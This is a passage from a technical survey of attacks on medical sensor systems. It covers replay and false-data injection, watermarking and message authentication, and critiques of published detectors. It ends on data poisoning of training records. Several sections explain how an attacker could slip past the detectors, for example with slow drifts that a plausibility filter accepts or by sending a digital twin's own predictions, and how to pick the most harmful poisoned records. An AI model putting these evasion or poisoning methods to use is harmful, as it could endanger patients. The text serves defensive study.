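Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to make every period slightly different on purpose. The controller adds a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its optimal input u*:

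u(k) = u*(k) + Δu(k)

The watermark Δu has mean zero and covariance Q, and the attacker does not know its value. In normal operation, it affects the readings shortly after the controller adds it. The filter receives Δu as an input, so it predicts this effect and the watermark does not change the residuals. A recording contains the effect of an old watermark but not of the current one.

With m sensors, the scaled squared residual averages m per step without an attack. During a replay, it approaches

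m + 2 × trace(CᵀP⁻¹CU), where U = FUFᵀ + BQBᵀ

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. U measures how much past watermarks contribute to the current prediction. The factor of 2 arises because the replayed recording contains the effect of the old watermarks and lacks the effect of the new ones, and both add to the mismatch.

The watermark also disturbs whatever the system is controlling. Engineers often measure control quality by a cost J, which adds the squared deviations from the target to the squared control effort, each with its own weight. The watermark raises this cost by

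ΔJ = trace[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

where V is the weight on control effort and S is a matrix calculated from the system and the cost weights. Doubling Q doubles both the added cost and the added residual. A designer can fix the highest acceptable cost and find the watermark that is easiest to detect, or fix the detectability and find the cheapest watermark. Liu, Mo and Johansson report that an optimal watermark for a system with several inputs can put all its randomness into one fixed combination of them.

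A watermark can make control considerably worse. The invented system above is optimal if deviations have a weight of 1 and effort a weight of 2, and the disturbances w and v have variances of 1 and 2. J is then 3, S is 2 and P is 4. A watermark with a variance of 0.15 raises J by 0.6, or 20%, but raises the average scaled squared residual during a replay only from 1 to 1.08. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chi-square test would need a window of about 1,700 readings to have an even chance of detecting the attack.

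A detector can identify a replay from fewer readings by using the watermark itself. The watermark determines which echo should be present, so the detector can check whether the residuals contain the negative of that echo. In the example, this reduces the number of readings needed from about 1,700 to about 140. If readings arrived every five minutes, detection would take 11 hours instead of six days.

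Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) reduce the watermark's effect on control performance by limiting how often the controller adds it. Their method continually updates the probability that an attack is under way and compares it with two thresholds, one for adding the watermark and one for raising the alarm.

A watermark also has to remain unpredictable. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán and colleagues) shows that the original scheme detects attackers who only eavesdrop, but not those who also work out how the system behaves. An attacker who can read the commands and predict their effects could remove the old watermark's effect from the recording and add the current one's. The replay then becomes a false data injection, and the attacker needs a model of the system, which an ordinary replay doesn't require.

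### Watermarking a drug dose

In an artificial pancreas, the control input is insulin, so a watermark would randomly give the patient slightly more or less than the calculated dose. The average dose could stay the same, but the pump can't reduce a dose below zero. When glucose is low and the pump has already stopped, the watermark could only add insulin, which would lower glucose further.

The echo would also be hard to find. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, as in the earlier dosing example, a random change of 0.1 units shifts it by about 4 mg/dL, spread over several hours. Bird and colleagues give 10 to 20% as the typical performance threshold for a glucose monitor's average error, which is 15 to 30 mg/dL at a glucose level of 150 mg/dL. A commercial sensor on their test rig had average errors of 5.6 to 7.0%, or 8 to 11 mg/dL at the same level. Because insulin is absorbed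 slowly, the effects of random changes every few minutes would also largely cancel before they reached the sensor. The monitor's own smoothing, typically over 5 to 15 minutes, is a smaller obstacle.

A larger or slower watermark would be easier to detect, but it would disturb the treatment more or take longer to reveal an attack. The system also needs an accurate model of the patient's varying response to insulin to predict the watermark's effect on the readings. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermark design to nonlinear systems, which removes one mathematical obstacle, but the patient's dose would still have to vary at random. The method therefore looks unpromising for insulin, though it may better suit treatments with a fast, measurable response. The weak test pulse that Foo Kune and colleagues proposed for heart implants follows a similar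 principle, because a recording wouldn't show the heart's response to it. A model that only reads an ECG has no control input to watermark.

Other methods don't change the dose. Ferrari and Teixeira (2017), in *Detection and Isolation of Replay Attacks through Sensor Watermarking*, pass each sensor's output through a filter before transmission, and the receiver reverses the filter to recover the reading. A recording made under old filter settings doesn't match the current ones, and the mismatch can help show when it was made. The method doesn't affect control in normal operation, but it requires modifying the sensor and keeping the filter settings secret from the attacker. A sensor that can store secret settings could also use ordinary cryptography.

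### Message authentication and freshness

Message authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The sensor and receiver share a secret key. The sensor uses the key and the reading to calculate a short tag, which it sends with the reading:

tag = MAC(key, reading)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, and that nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker who changes a reading from 75 to 190 can't produce the matching tag without the key.

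An attacker who records both the reading and its tag, however, can send them again, and the receiver's calculation will still succeed. Encryption alone doesn't help either. As Batista and colleagues explain, an encrypted message can have its effect on the receiver even if the attacker can't read it. The system also needs freshness, or proof that the sensor produced the message now and not earlier. The sensor can provide this by including something that changes each time:

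tag = MAC(key, counter and reading)

The changing part can be a counter, a timestamp, or a random number that the receiver has just sent as a challenge. The sender must include it when calculating the tag, or an attacker could attach a new value to an old reading.

| Method | The receiver accepts a message if | What the device needs | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | its number is higher than the last one accepted | Memory that survives a change of battery | The attacker can hold back new messages and deliver them later |
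| Timestamp | its time is recent enough | A clock that agrees with the receiver's | A replay within the permitted delay, or a clock that the attacker has changed |
| Challenge | its tag includes the random number just sent | A radio that listens as well as transmits | A delay within the time allowed for the answer |

A counter lets the receiver check the order of messages but not their age. An attacker who holds back each of a glucose monitor's messages for an hour, then forwards them in order, keeps the receiver an hour behind even though every message has a valid counter. The receiver can detect the initial gap if it treats missing data as a possible attack and not just a poor connection.

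A 4-byte counter and an 8-byte tag add 12 bytes to each message. For a glucose monitor that transmits every five minutes, this comes to only about 3.5 kilobytes a day. For an ECG monitor that takes 250 two-byte samples (500 bytes) a second, one counter and tag per second would add 2.4%, but a separate counter and tag for every sample would make the stream seven times as large. The ECG monitor therefore has to group its samples, and the receiver can't verify a group until all of it has arrived.

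Challenges use more energy because the sensor has to keep its radio on to receive them. They are easier to justify for occasional pump commands than for a continuous stream. Bluetooth Low Energy encryption already includes a packet counter and an authentication tag, so a device that uses it correctly doesn't need to add its own for that link. This protection ends at the phone, so malware there could still send old readings to the cloud unless the cloud receives the sensor's own tag and freshness information with each reading.

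None of these methods helps against a recording played into the sensor itself. Foo Kune and colleagues made an ECG machine register a false heartbeat by transmitting a signal to it. Even with these methods, the machine would have given the false signal a correct tag and a current counter, because it measured that signal at that moment. Cryptography can show which device produced a reading and when, but not whether the signal came from the patient's body.

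### Replayed commands to an insulin pump

In October 2016, two public notices reported inadequate protection against replay in the Animas OneTouch Ping, a commercial product made up of an insulin pump and a handheld glucose meter that also served as the pump's remote control. The security company Rapid7 had found that an attacker could record the radio commands sent between the two devices and replay them, including commands to deliver insulin. ICS-CERT's *Animas OneTouch Ping Insulin Pump Vulnerabilities* (2016), an advisory from the US government's team for the security of industrial control systems, lists all versions of the product as affected.

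The pump and its remote control communicated without encryption. When the patient paired them, they generated a checksum, normally used to detect transmission errors, and used it as if it were a secret key. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Animas OneTouch Ping insulin pump contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2016), this value stayed the same every time they connected. An old exchange therefore remained valid in new sessions. An attacker could also forge acknowledgements, making the remote control wrongly treat a command as completed.

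The two notices rate the danger differently. ICS-CERT gave the replay flaw 6.4 out of 10 and judged that an attack would take high skill. The CERT Coordination Center gave the flaws a combined score of 9.3, using an older version of the rating system and assuming that attackers could reach the pump from further away. Neither notice reports an attack on a patient.

Animas did not plan to update the pump's software. It recommended settings that would limit the damage:

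- Patients could turn off the radio, but then had to enter glucose readings into the pump by hand.
- They could limit the size of a single dose, the total over two hours, and the daily total. The pump would refuse anything above these limits and raise an alarm.
- They could make the pump vibrate before a remotely requested dose, which gave them a chance to cancel it.

The dose limits work even if the pump can't distinguish a replayed command from a new one, because they restrict the total amount delivered. Patients could change the limits only on the pump, so an attacker who imitated the remote control couldn't remove them. But the limits don't prevent an unnecessary dose that stays below them, and a sleeping patient may miss the vibration. The case involved no machine learning, but a model that calculates the right dose would not protect a patient whose pump also accepts commands replayed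 by an attacker.

### Recorded voices and heartbeats

Biometric systems compare a new sample from a person with a stored one. In healthcare, they can control access to records or confirm which patient is wearing a sensor. *Security, Privacy, and Usability in Continuous Authentication* (Baig and Eskeland, 2021) surveys systems that keep checking the user's identity during a session, and identifies replay as one of the main security problems for these systems. Physical features change little, so an attacker can use a good copy long after recording it.

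The usual accuracy figures measure how often a system confuses one person with another, not how well it resists replay. One voice recognition system in the survey identified its 18 users with 97% accuracy and wrongly accepted 0.1% of attempts. A recording of the right person still counts as a correct match, so the system needs a separate way to tell live speech from a loudspeaker.

Researchers compare such methods in the ASVspoof challenges, which are competitions in detecting fake speech. The challenges report each system's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to accept fake samples as often as it rejects genuine ones. In 2019, the best system's equal error rate for replayed speech was below 1%, but the organisers had simulated the rooms and loudspeakers. In 2021, they tested the systems on speech replayed in real rooms, and the best rate was about 24%. The entrants had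 trained on the simulated data, so the comparison shows how badly detectors can fail under conditions missing from their training data. ASVspoof 5, in 2024, concentrated on computer-generated speech and had no separate replay task, so it didn't show whether replay detection had improved.

Replay also works against systems that identify people by their heartbeat. In *Broken Hearted* (2017), Eberz, Paoletti and colleagues attacked the Nymi Band, a wristband that recognised its wearer by their ECG. They collected heart signals from 41 people and played them into the band's electrodes, with equipment ranging from a laboratory signal generator to an ordinary audio player. Recordings made with the band itself succeeded in 81% of cases. Recordings from other ECG devices succeeded in 43%, and in 62% after the researchers adjusted them to resemble the band's signals, so an ECG recorded for medical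 purposes can help someone impersonate the patient.

A voice system can defeat a simple recording by asking the speaker to say a new phrase, which works like a cryptographic challenge, but this doesn't stop a convincing synthetic voice. An ECG system can't use the same defense because a heart can't produce a new waveform on request. A patient also can't replace a leaked ECG the way they could change a leaked password.

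## Detecting false and replayed data in medical sensor streams

Where cryptography can't tell whether a reading is true, detectors examine the values themselves and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

Detectors rely on three kinds of evidence. Sensors may contradict each other, as when an ECG shows a heart rate of 75 beats per minute and the blood pressure trace shows a rate of 140. A signal may depart sharply from its recent values, as when a temperature reading jumps by two degrees within a minute. Readings may also be normal for most people but unusual for the patient, such as a resting heart rate of 85 in an athlete whose heart usually beats 50 times a minute.

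All three also occur without an attack, because electrodes come loose, patients stand up and people fall ill. A detector that mistakes a real emergency for tampering could delay treatment, so false alarms matter as much as missed attacks.

### Checking the ECG against blood pressure

Each contraction of the heart produces an R peak in the ECG and, shortly afterwards, a peak in arterial blood pressure. Cai and Venkatasubramanian's detector uses this link to check one signal against the other. It takes three seconds of both signals, rescales each to run from 0 to 1, and plots the two values at each moment as a point. The points trace a looping curve. The detector then lays a 50 by 50 grid over the curve and marks every cell that contains a point, producing a small black-and-white image.

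Training takes 10 minutes of data from the patient. One set of images pairs the patient's blood pressure with their own ECG, and a second set pairs it with other people's ECGs. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the main ways in which data vary, then extracts 10 patterns from each set. The detector rebuilds every new image twice, once from each set of patterns:

u′ = PᵀP(u − μ) + μ

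Here, u is the image as a list of 2,500 cells, μ is the average image in the set, and P represents the 10 patterns. If the patterns from the mismatched set give the closer copy of the image, the detector raises an alarm.

The researchers built detectors for 33 people, 21 of whom had abnormal heart rhythms, and tested each on 25 minutes of data recorded after the training period.

| ECG given to the detector | Error |
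|---|---|
| The patient's own | 3.78% wrongly flagged |
| From another person in the group | 0.47% missed |
| From a person outside the group | 1.14% missed |
| Artificial, with the patient's heart rate and wave shapes | 1.77% missed |
| Artificial, with the patient's wave shapes but an unusual heart rate | 1.31% missed |

The artificial ECGs imitate an attacker who knows a good deal about the patient. However, the program that generated them didn't time their beats to the patient's own, so they were out of step with the blood pressure. An attacker who could time false beats to the real pulse would be a harder test.

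The same timing might expose a replay, a case that Cai and Venkatasubramanian leave out. If an attacker replays only the ECG, its old beats won't line up with the current pressure waves. If the attacker replays both signals from the same recording, they will line up, so the method needs a reference signal that the attacker can't change. The researchers call this a strong assumption and suggest measuring blood pressure on the same wrist-worn device that runs the detector.

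They also accept some false alarms so that they miss few attacks. But a day contains 28,800 three-second windows, so a false alarm rate of 3.78% would produce about 1,090 false alarms per patient per day, or one every 80 seconds. When they reversed the roles and checked blood pressure against a trusted ECG, the rate rose to 6.04% of genuine windows.

### Finding parts that don't belong together

A detector with only one sensor can compare different parts of the same recording. In *Combating False Data Injection Attacks on Human-Centric Sensing Applications*, Xin, Phoha and Salekin (2022) study an attacker who mixes pieces of other people's recordings into a patient's sensor stream. Jogging data from someone else could convince a carer that a patient with diabetes has been exercising, and pulse data from a stressed person could make a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder seem to be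 getting worse.

In this scenario, a second system continuously checks the wearer's identity. It would reject a recording entirely from someone else but may accept a mixture, because much of the signal is still the wearer's own. The attack worked best when 50 to 60% of the signal was forged, which was enough to mislead the health application and still pass the identity check.

The detector looks for at least one pair of segments that come from different people. It uses a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through identical copies of a neural network and compares the results. The network learns to tell whether two segments match rather than what a particular person's signal looks like, so it can work on people who weren't in the training data. The researchers tested the detector only on such people.

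They trained the network with multiple instance learning, in which only the recording as a whole has a label. A recording is labeled "attacked" if at least one pair of segments doesn't match, and "clean" if every pair does. The developers don't have to mark the forged pieces.

The detector reached an average F1 score of 92.66% across two phone motion datasets and one wrist pulse dataset. Smoothing the joins between genuine and forged pieces didn't significantly affect its performance, which suggests that it recognised more than abrupt transitions. However, the pulse data came from only 15 people, with four in each test set.

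The approach can miss replayed data, because an earlier recording of the patient contains segments from only one person, so all of them should match. Xin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker has plenty of data from other people but none from the victim.

### A model of one patient

A digital twin here is a model that learns one patient's normal pattern and predicts what the sensors should read next. In *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026) built one from a public dataset of 16,318 samples, which they describe as coming from a single person. (IoMT stands for Internet of Medical Things, meaning networked medical devices.) The dataset's eight channels record quantities such as heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and skin temperature.

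The twin links sensors whose readings tend to rise and fall together. It combines each sensor's value with those of its linked neighbours and passes the last 10 steps through a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It then predicts the change from the latest reading. As in the analysis of replay, a Kalman filter then gives the residual.

A simple threshold on the size of the residual did worse than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.382 compared with 0.5 for chance, and it flagged 99.5% of clean windows. The detector therefore calculates 18 measures from each window of 30 residuals. They describe how large and persistent the residuals are, whether the usual correlations between sensors have changed, how abruptly the residuals jump, and whether each residual resembles the one before, which it shouldn't if the model is accurate. A small neural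 network with about 8,200 parameters classifies sequences of these measures.

This network detected 97.3% of attacked windows and flagged 3.6% of clean ones. Its F1 score was 0.943, compared with 0.546 for the same type of network given measures calculated from the raw readings. Alkhammash and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the twin and the measures derived from it.

This explanation is less certain because the twin's average error was only 7.4% lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last reading. Much of the benefit may come from analysing changes between readings instead of absolute values, which needs no model of the patient. Calculating the 18 measures from the residuals of the simple forecast would help test this, but the researchers report no such comparison.

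The paper is also unclear about what data the twin receives during an attack. It first describes the twin as using only clean past data, so that false readings can't influence it, but later describes each prediction as starting from the latest reading received. A system in use can't identify which recent readings are clean. If it starts from the latest reading, a slow drift in the readings will shift the predictions too and keep the residuals small.

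The test was also small, with 15 attacks on one person, each lasting 30 to 80 readings, and the many attacked windows largely overlap. The researchers labelled deviations below half a standard deviation as normal, so missing the start of an attack, when deviations are that small, doesn't lower the score. They report no test on a patient who deteriorated. A sudden illness also departs from the patient's normal pattern, so a detector trained only on healthy data could flag it as an attack.

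### Attention across sensors and across time

DSTAN-Med, a detector by Hasan and colleagues, uses a single neural network to detect both contradictions between sensors and breaks in a signal's pattern over time. It takes the last 15 readings from six sensors and outputs whether any of them is false.

The network relies on attention, an operation that updates each part of an input with a weighted average of all the parts:

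A = softmax(QKᵀ/√L)V

Q, K and V are the input multiplied by three different sets of learned weights. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of parts of the input, dividing by √L keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. In one branch of DSTAN-Med, the parts are the sensors, and L is 15, the number of time steps. If blood oxygen seems to collapse while breathing and heart rate stay normal, this branch can detect the mismatch. In the other branch, the parts are the time steps, so the network can compare the start of a drift with its end.

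The network adds the two results and then processes groups of three neighbouring steps to pick up finer detail. It repeats this procedure seven times. An extra row alongside the six sensors collects a summary of the window, which the network uses to make its decision.

Hasan and colleagues argue that the network's two branches can't duplicate each other because one applies attention across sensors and the other across time. Removing attention across sensors lowered sensitivity from 88.6% to 79.4%, and removing attention across time lowered it to 76.7%. Both branches therefore help, but they must overlap considerably, because the network still caught more than three quarters of the attacked windows with only one of them.

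The researchers trained and tested the network separately on each of three datasets. The table shows the results for the weakest attacks, averaged over spikes, stuck values, drifts and offsets. TranAD is the best of the four earlier detectors in the comparison.

| Dataset | Source | DSTAN-Med sensitivity | DSTAN-Med precision | TranAD sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet-2012 | 3,643 intensive care records | 73.3% | 87.6% | 65.6% |
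| MIMIC-III Waveform | 22,317 intensive care records | 72.5% | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| WESAD | 15 healthy people with wearables | 68.2% | 84.4% | 60.8% |

DSTAN-Med trains on labelled examples of the four attack patterns in the test, whereas TranAD was designed to learn normal behaviour without such labels. This gives DSTAN-Med an advantage in the comparison that is unrelated to its two branches. The WESAD result also depends on only two or three people, because the test set is 15% of 15 participants.

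DSTAN-Med reached 84.3% sensitivity and 91.2% precision on PhysioNet-2012 with all four patterns mixed together. These are the study's best-known figures, but the experiment that removed parts of the network gives 88.6% sensitivity for the full version under what appear to be the same conditions. Hasan and colleagues also describe the mixed test as several attacks running at once on different sensors, although their published procedure alters one sensor at a time.

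Two of the datasets contain 25 readings per second, so DSTAN-Med's 15-reading window covers 0.6 seconds, less than one heartbeat at 75 beats per minute. A "gradual" drift in these tests lasts 10 or 20 readings, which is 0.4 or 0.8 seconds. The results therefore don't show whether DSTAN-Med would detect a drift that takes an hour and a half, such as the false rise in glucose described earlier.

### A filter that cancels alarms

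DSTAN-Med sends every alarm through a plausibility filter. The filter cancels the alarm if both of these conditions hold for every sensor c:

l_c ≤ x_c(t) ≤ u_c

|x_c(t) − x_c(t − 1)| ≤ Δ_c

The reading must lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and must not have changed by more than Δ since the previous step. For heart rate, the limits are 20 and 300 beats per minute, with a maximum change of 5. For blood oxygen, they are 50% and 100%, with a maximum change of 1 percentage point.

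The filter is meant to remove false alarms about unusual but possible readings, but a careful attacker produces the same kind of readings. Suppose a patient's heart is racing at 140 beats per minute and the attacker reports a constant 75. The first false value is a drop of 65, so the filter lets the alarm through as valid. After that, the reading stays constant and in range, so the filter cancels every further alarm as long as the other sensors show nothing unusual. An attacker who adds 4 beats per minute at each step can move a steady reading from 80 to 180 in 25 steps without exceeding either limit.

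Hasan and colleagues report that on PhysioNet-2012 the filter raised precision by 3.8 points and sensitivity by 0.2. The filter can only cancel alarms, so it can't find additional attacks and would be expected to lower sensitivity. The 0.2-point gain probably reflects random variation between training runs, with five runs for each version.

The reported precision and sensitivity imply that the filter removed about a third of the false alarms and practically none of the correct ones. The second result is harder to explain, because it would require almost every detected attack to coincide with an out-of-range reading or a rapid change on some sensor.

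Some details of the experiment may have contributed. As printed, the weakest stuck values lie between zero and one standard deviation of the signal. If the researchers applied this to raw heart rates, the false readings would be close to zero and fail the range check. They also set the limits on change for data with 25 readings per second, but PhysioNet-2012 consists of irregularly spaced bedside records. A change of 5 beats per minute, which would be enormous in a twenty-fifth of a second, is ordinary between two chart entries, so genuine variation would often stop the filter from acting.

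Neither detail explains why the filter also raised precision on the two 25-hertz datasets, by 3.6 and 4.2 points, with drawbacks the researchers call negligible. In one of them, MIMIC-III, an attacker could raise the heart rate by 100 beats per minute in 0.8 seconds without breaking the limit. A count of cancelled alarms for each attack pattern would show why precision rose, but the paper doesn't include one.

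Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know the patient's current condition can't mislead clinicians while keeping the readings in range and changing them slowly. But their scenario lets the attacker intercept the readings, which reveal that condition, and assumes the attacker roughly knows the plausible ranges. The paper's abstract also describes the filter the other way round, as suppressing attack signatures that violate the limits. It would be safest to use such limits to raise an alarm whenever a reading is impossible, and never to cancel an alarm because a reading is plausible.

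### Synthetic attacks

All of these studies tested their detectors on artificial attacks. Hasan and colleagues explain that public datasets lack real attacks because such attacks are crimes and trials on equipment in use would endanger patients. The dataset behind the digital twin is nearly an exception because it includes attacks that its creators staged on a test network, but Alkhammash and colleagues kept its clean readings and added their own attacks.

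When attacks are artificial, researchers know exactly which readings are false. But the same program usually generates both the training and test attacks, so a detector can learn patterns specific to that program.

Artificial data also contain far more attacks than any hospital would see. The 5% chance of an attack starting at each clean step in the DSTAN-Med procedure may sound small, but a window counts as attacked if even one of its 15 steps is false. The share of attacked windows follows from the published settings:

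- Between two attacks there are on average 0.95/0.05 = 19 clean steps.
- The average attack lasts 1 step for spikes, 7 for stuck values, 15 for drifts and 17.5 for offsets. If all types and strengths are equally common, the overall average is 10.1 steps.
- The share of clean steps is therefore 19/(19 + 10.1) = 65%.
- For a window to be clean, its first step must be clean and no attack may start in the next 14. The probability is 0.652 × 0.95¹⁴ = 0.318.

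About 68% of the windows therefore contain an attack. The share is 63% with only the weakest attacks and 71% with only the strongest. Hasan and colleagues write that they weighted the training examples to compensate for attacks being rare, but under this procedure clean windows are rarer than attacked ones.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Bayes' rule shows how precision depends on the share of windows that contain an attack:

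precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Here s is the sensitivity, π the share of attacked windows, and f the false alarm rate, meaning the share of clean windows that cause an alarm. Hasan and colleagues report s = 0.843 and a precision of 0.912 for mixed attacks, but not f. Solving the equation with π = 0.682 gives

f = (0.843 × 0.682 × 0.088) / (0.912 × 0.318) = 0.174

So DSTAN-Med would raise a false alarm on about 17% of clean windows. This is easy to overlook because the test contains so few clean windows.

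Suppose one window in 10,000 contains an attack. Among a million windows, 100 are attacked, and the detector finds 84 of them. It also raises about 174,000 false alarms on the 999,900 clean windows. Precision falls from 91.2% to 0.05%, so about one alarm in 2,070 is genuine.

This result assumes that the test windows follow the published procedure, that all attack types and strengths are equally common, and that the detector makes errors as often in use as in the test. Estimating π from only the weakest or only the strongest attacks changes the result to one genuine alarm in 1,600 or 2,300. If only 5% of the test windows had contained an attack, the false alarm rate would be 0.43%, and still only about one alarm in 50 would be genuine. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and the true share may be much lower for most patients.

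The other detectors perform better, but not well enough. The false alarm rates in the table for the first two come directly from the studies.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision if 1 window in 10,000 is attacked | Alarms for each genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG against blood pressure | 98.9% | 3.8% | 0.26% | 380 |
| Digital twin | 97.3% | 3.6% | 0.27% | 370 |
| DSTAN-Med | 84.3% | 17.4% | 0.05% | 2,070 |

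The windows differ in length, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but they show that the false alarm rate matters far more than sensitivity at this level. For half of its alarms to be genuine, DSTAN-Med would have to raise false alarms on no more than about one in 12,000 clean windows.

Counting windows also makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A long attack fills many windows, so a system could wait for several alarms in a row before alerting anyone. Requiring three would reduce a false alarm rate of 17.4% to about 0.5% if errors in successive windows were independent, but they aren't, because overlapping windows share most of their readings and a loose electrode disturbs many windows in a row. Waiting would also give the attacker more time, and short attacks might never cause enough alarms.

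### Attackers who know about the detector

The digital twin study comes closest to testing an adaptive attacker. In one of its five attacks, the attacker has a copy of the twin and bases the false readings on the twin's predictions. If the attacker sent those predictions unchanged, the residual would be zero, for the same reason that an attack of the form a = Hc goes undetected in a power grid.

The simulated attacker adds 1.5 standard deviations to every prediction, which creates a residual that the detector can find. An attacker could hide an emergency without adding this error, because the unaltered predictions already describe the patient's normal condition. Alkhammash and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the twin could in theory avoid detection, but they consider this beyond practical attackers. They also leave out attacks on the final classifier.

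*ROAST* aims to improve detectors by choosing their training data. The researchers first attack a prediction model for each patient and measure how strongly the attack alters that patient's readings. They then train the detector only on the patients whose readings changed less, together with examples of attacks on them. They expect more regular data from fewer patients to leave less room for false readings to pass as normal. Some of the attacks are called white-box, but this describes only the attacker's full knowledge of the medical prediction model, since the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists.

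The method raised sensitivity by an average of 16.2% for black-box attacks and 3.9% for a single-step gradient attack, relative to training on clean data from all patients. It also raised average sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.71 for the patients whose data it excluded. However, four of the five detectors treat about half of their training data as abnormal. When these data contain no attacks, such a detector will flag about half of similar clean readings, so the initial sensitivity of 0.65 is little better than chance.

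The improvement didn't extend to every attack. Against projected gradient descent, average sensitivity was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for training on all patients plus examples of attacks. One detector compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and its precision under the single-step attack fell from 0.60 to 0.39. The researchers compare sensitivity, but not false alarms, between the included and excluded patients. False alarms could occur mainly among excluded patients whose readings are irregular but genuine.

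An attacker who knew about the detector could pursue both goals together by choosing the change Δ that minimises

L(f(x + Δ), y) + λ × s(x + Δ)

The first term is low when the prediction model f gives the output y that the attacker wants. The second is low when the detector's anomaly score s is low, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. *ROAST* leaves this kind of attack to future work and predicts that it will be most effective against neural network detectors, whose scores have usable gradients. Hasan and colleagues also leave attacks that use knowledge of DSTAN-Med to future work.

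Each detector therefore depends on the attacker lacking something, either knowledge or access.

| Detector | What the attacker must lack | A way past it that the study doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| ECG against blood pressure | Control of the reference signal and past recordings of the patient | Replacing both signals together |
| Siamese network | Recordings of the patient | Replaying the patient's own data |
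| Digital twin | Knowledge of the final classifier | Sending the twin's predictions unaltered |
| DSTAN-Med | Knowledge of the network, its weights and its thresholds | Changing several sensors consistently |
| *ROAST* | Knowledge that a detector exists | Lowering the anomaly score during the attack |

The first two requirements are the easiest to violate, because anyone who can intercept a patient's sensor stream can also record it. The last three concern the detector's design. A manufacturer can try to keep the design secret, but an attacker might learn it from a purchased device or a published paper.

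None of the five studies tests a long replay of the patient's own readings from all sensors. Hasan and colleagues count single false values and frozen readings as replay, but neither reproduces how readings naturally change over time. In a long replay from all sensors, the only evidence may be the point where old data replaces current data. At 25 readings per second, that point stays within a 15-step window for less than a second.

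## False data in the records used for retraining

If a manufacturer retrains its model on stored readings, false readings that got past a detector can do harm long after the attack has ended. They poison the training set, and the new version of the model carries the error to every patient who uses it, including those whose sensors nobody tampered with. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes this risk for personalised medicine, where someone who controls a few devices could submit false measurements that affect the treatment of many people.

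### From stored reading to training example

A training example usually needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. In glucose prediction, the label can be the reading that arrived 30 minutes later, so no person has to check it. If the model uses the past hour of readings, taken every five minutes, one false reading becomes the label of one example and part of the input in 12 others.

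In other systems, a doctor or an existing model assigns the labels. If a recording misleads the model, it is stored with the wrong diagnosis. Attackers can also exploit a labelling rule. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes attackers who sent normal-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The system labelled the emails as spam because of the address, and the filter then trained on them.

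Some attackers could get false data into a hospital's records without breaking into any system. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical group of people who book ordinary appointments and report scripted symptoms. Software that writes up the visits adds the false histories to the hospital's records, which are later used to train other models.

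Poisoning can lower a model's overall accuracy or cause errors only in cases the attacker chooses. An overall drop is easier to notice. The noise that Marulli and colleagues added to voice recordings used for training is of the first type, although they didn't choose it to maximize the damage.

### One false record among ten

In a hypothetical example, a model learns how much insulin to recommend for a meal by fitting a straight line to ten records. The meals contain 10 to 100 grams of carbohydrate, in steps of 10, and each patient received 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams. The line fits the records perfectly, and the model recommends 1 unit for a 10-gram meal.

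An attacker now adds an eleventh record, in which a patient received 10 units for 10 grams. Both values lie within the range of the genuine data, so a simple range check accepts them. The least-squares line, which minimises the sum of squared errors, changes to

dose = 2.68 + 0.0635 × grams

| Training records | Dose for 10 g | Dose for 50 g | Dose for 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten genuine records | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
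| With a false record at 10 g, 9 units too high | 3.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| With a false record at 55 g, 9 units too high | 1.8 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

The false record at 10 grams more than triples the dose for a small snack. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, as in the earlier dosing example, the extra 2.3 units would lower it by about 92 mg/dL. The same error in the middle of the range adds only 0.8 units.

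The difference comes from leverage, which is the fraction of a record's error that the fitted line takes over at that point:

leverage = 1/N + (x − x̄)²/S

N is the number of records, x the carbohydrate in the record, x̄ the average carbohydrate over all records, and S the sum of the records' squared distances from that average. The leverage is 0.257 for the false record at 10 grams and 0.091 for the one at 55 grams. Multiplying each by the error of 9 units gives the 2.3 and 0.8 units above.

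A false record has less leverage when there are more genuine records. With 100 records for each meal size instead of one, the false record at 10 grams would add only 0.03 units. An attacker who wants to shift such a line therefore has to falsify a sizeable share of the data. Some other models are more fragile. Ramirez and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which one record, computed for the attack, raised the error of a support vector machine to between 15 and 20%.

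### Choosing the most harmful records

To find the most harmful records, the attacker has to predict how the model will change when the manufacturer retrains it. Jagielski and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

D_tr is the set of genuine training records, D_p the set of false ones, θ the model's weights and L the training loss. W is the retrained model's error on a separate set of clean records, D′. The inner problem is the manufacturer's ordinary training. In the outer problem, the attacker changes a false record slightly, calculates how the retrained weights would change, and keeps changing the record in whichever direction raises the error. An attacker who wants to harm particular patients calculates W for those patients only.

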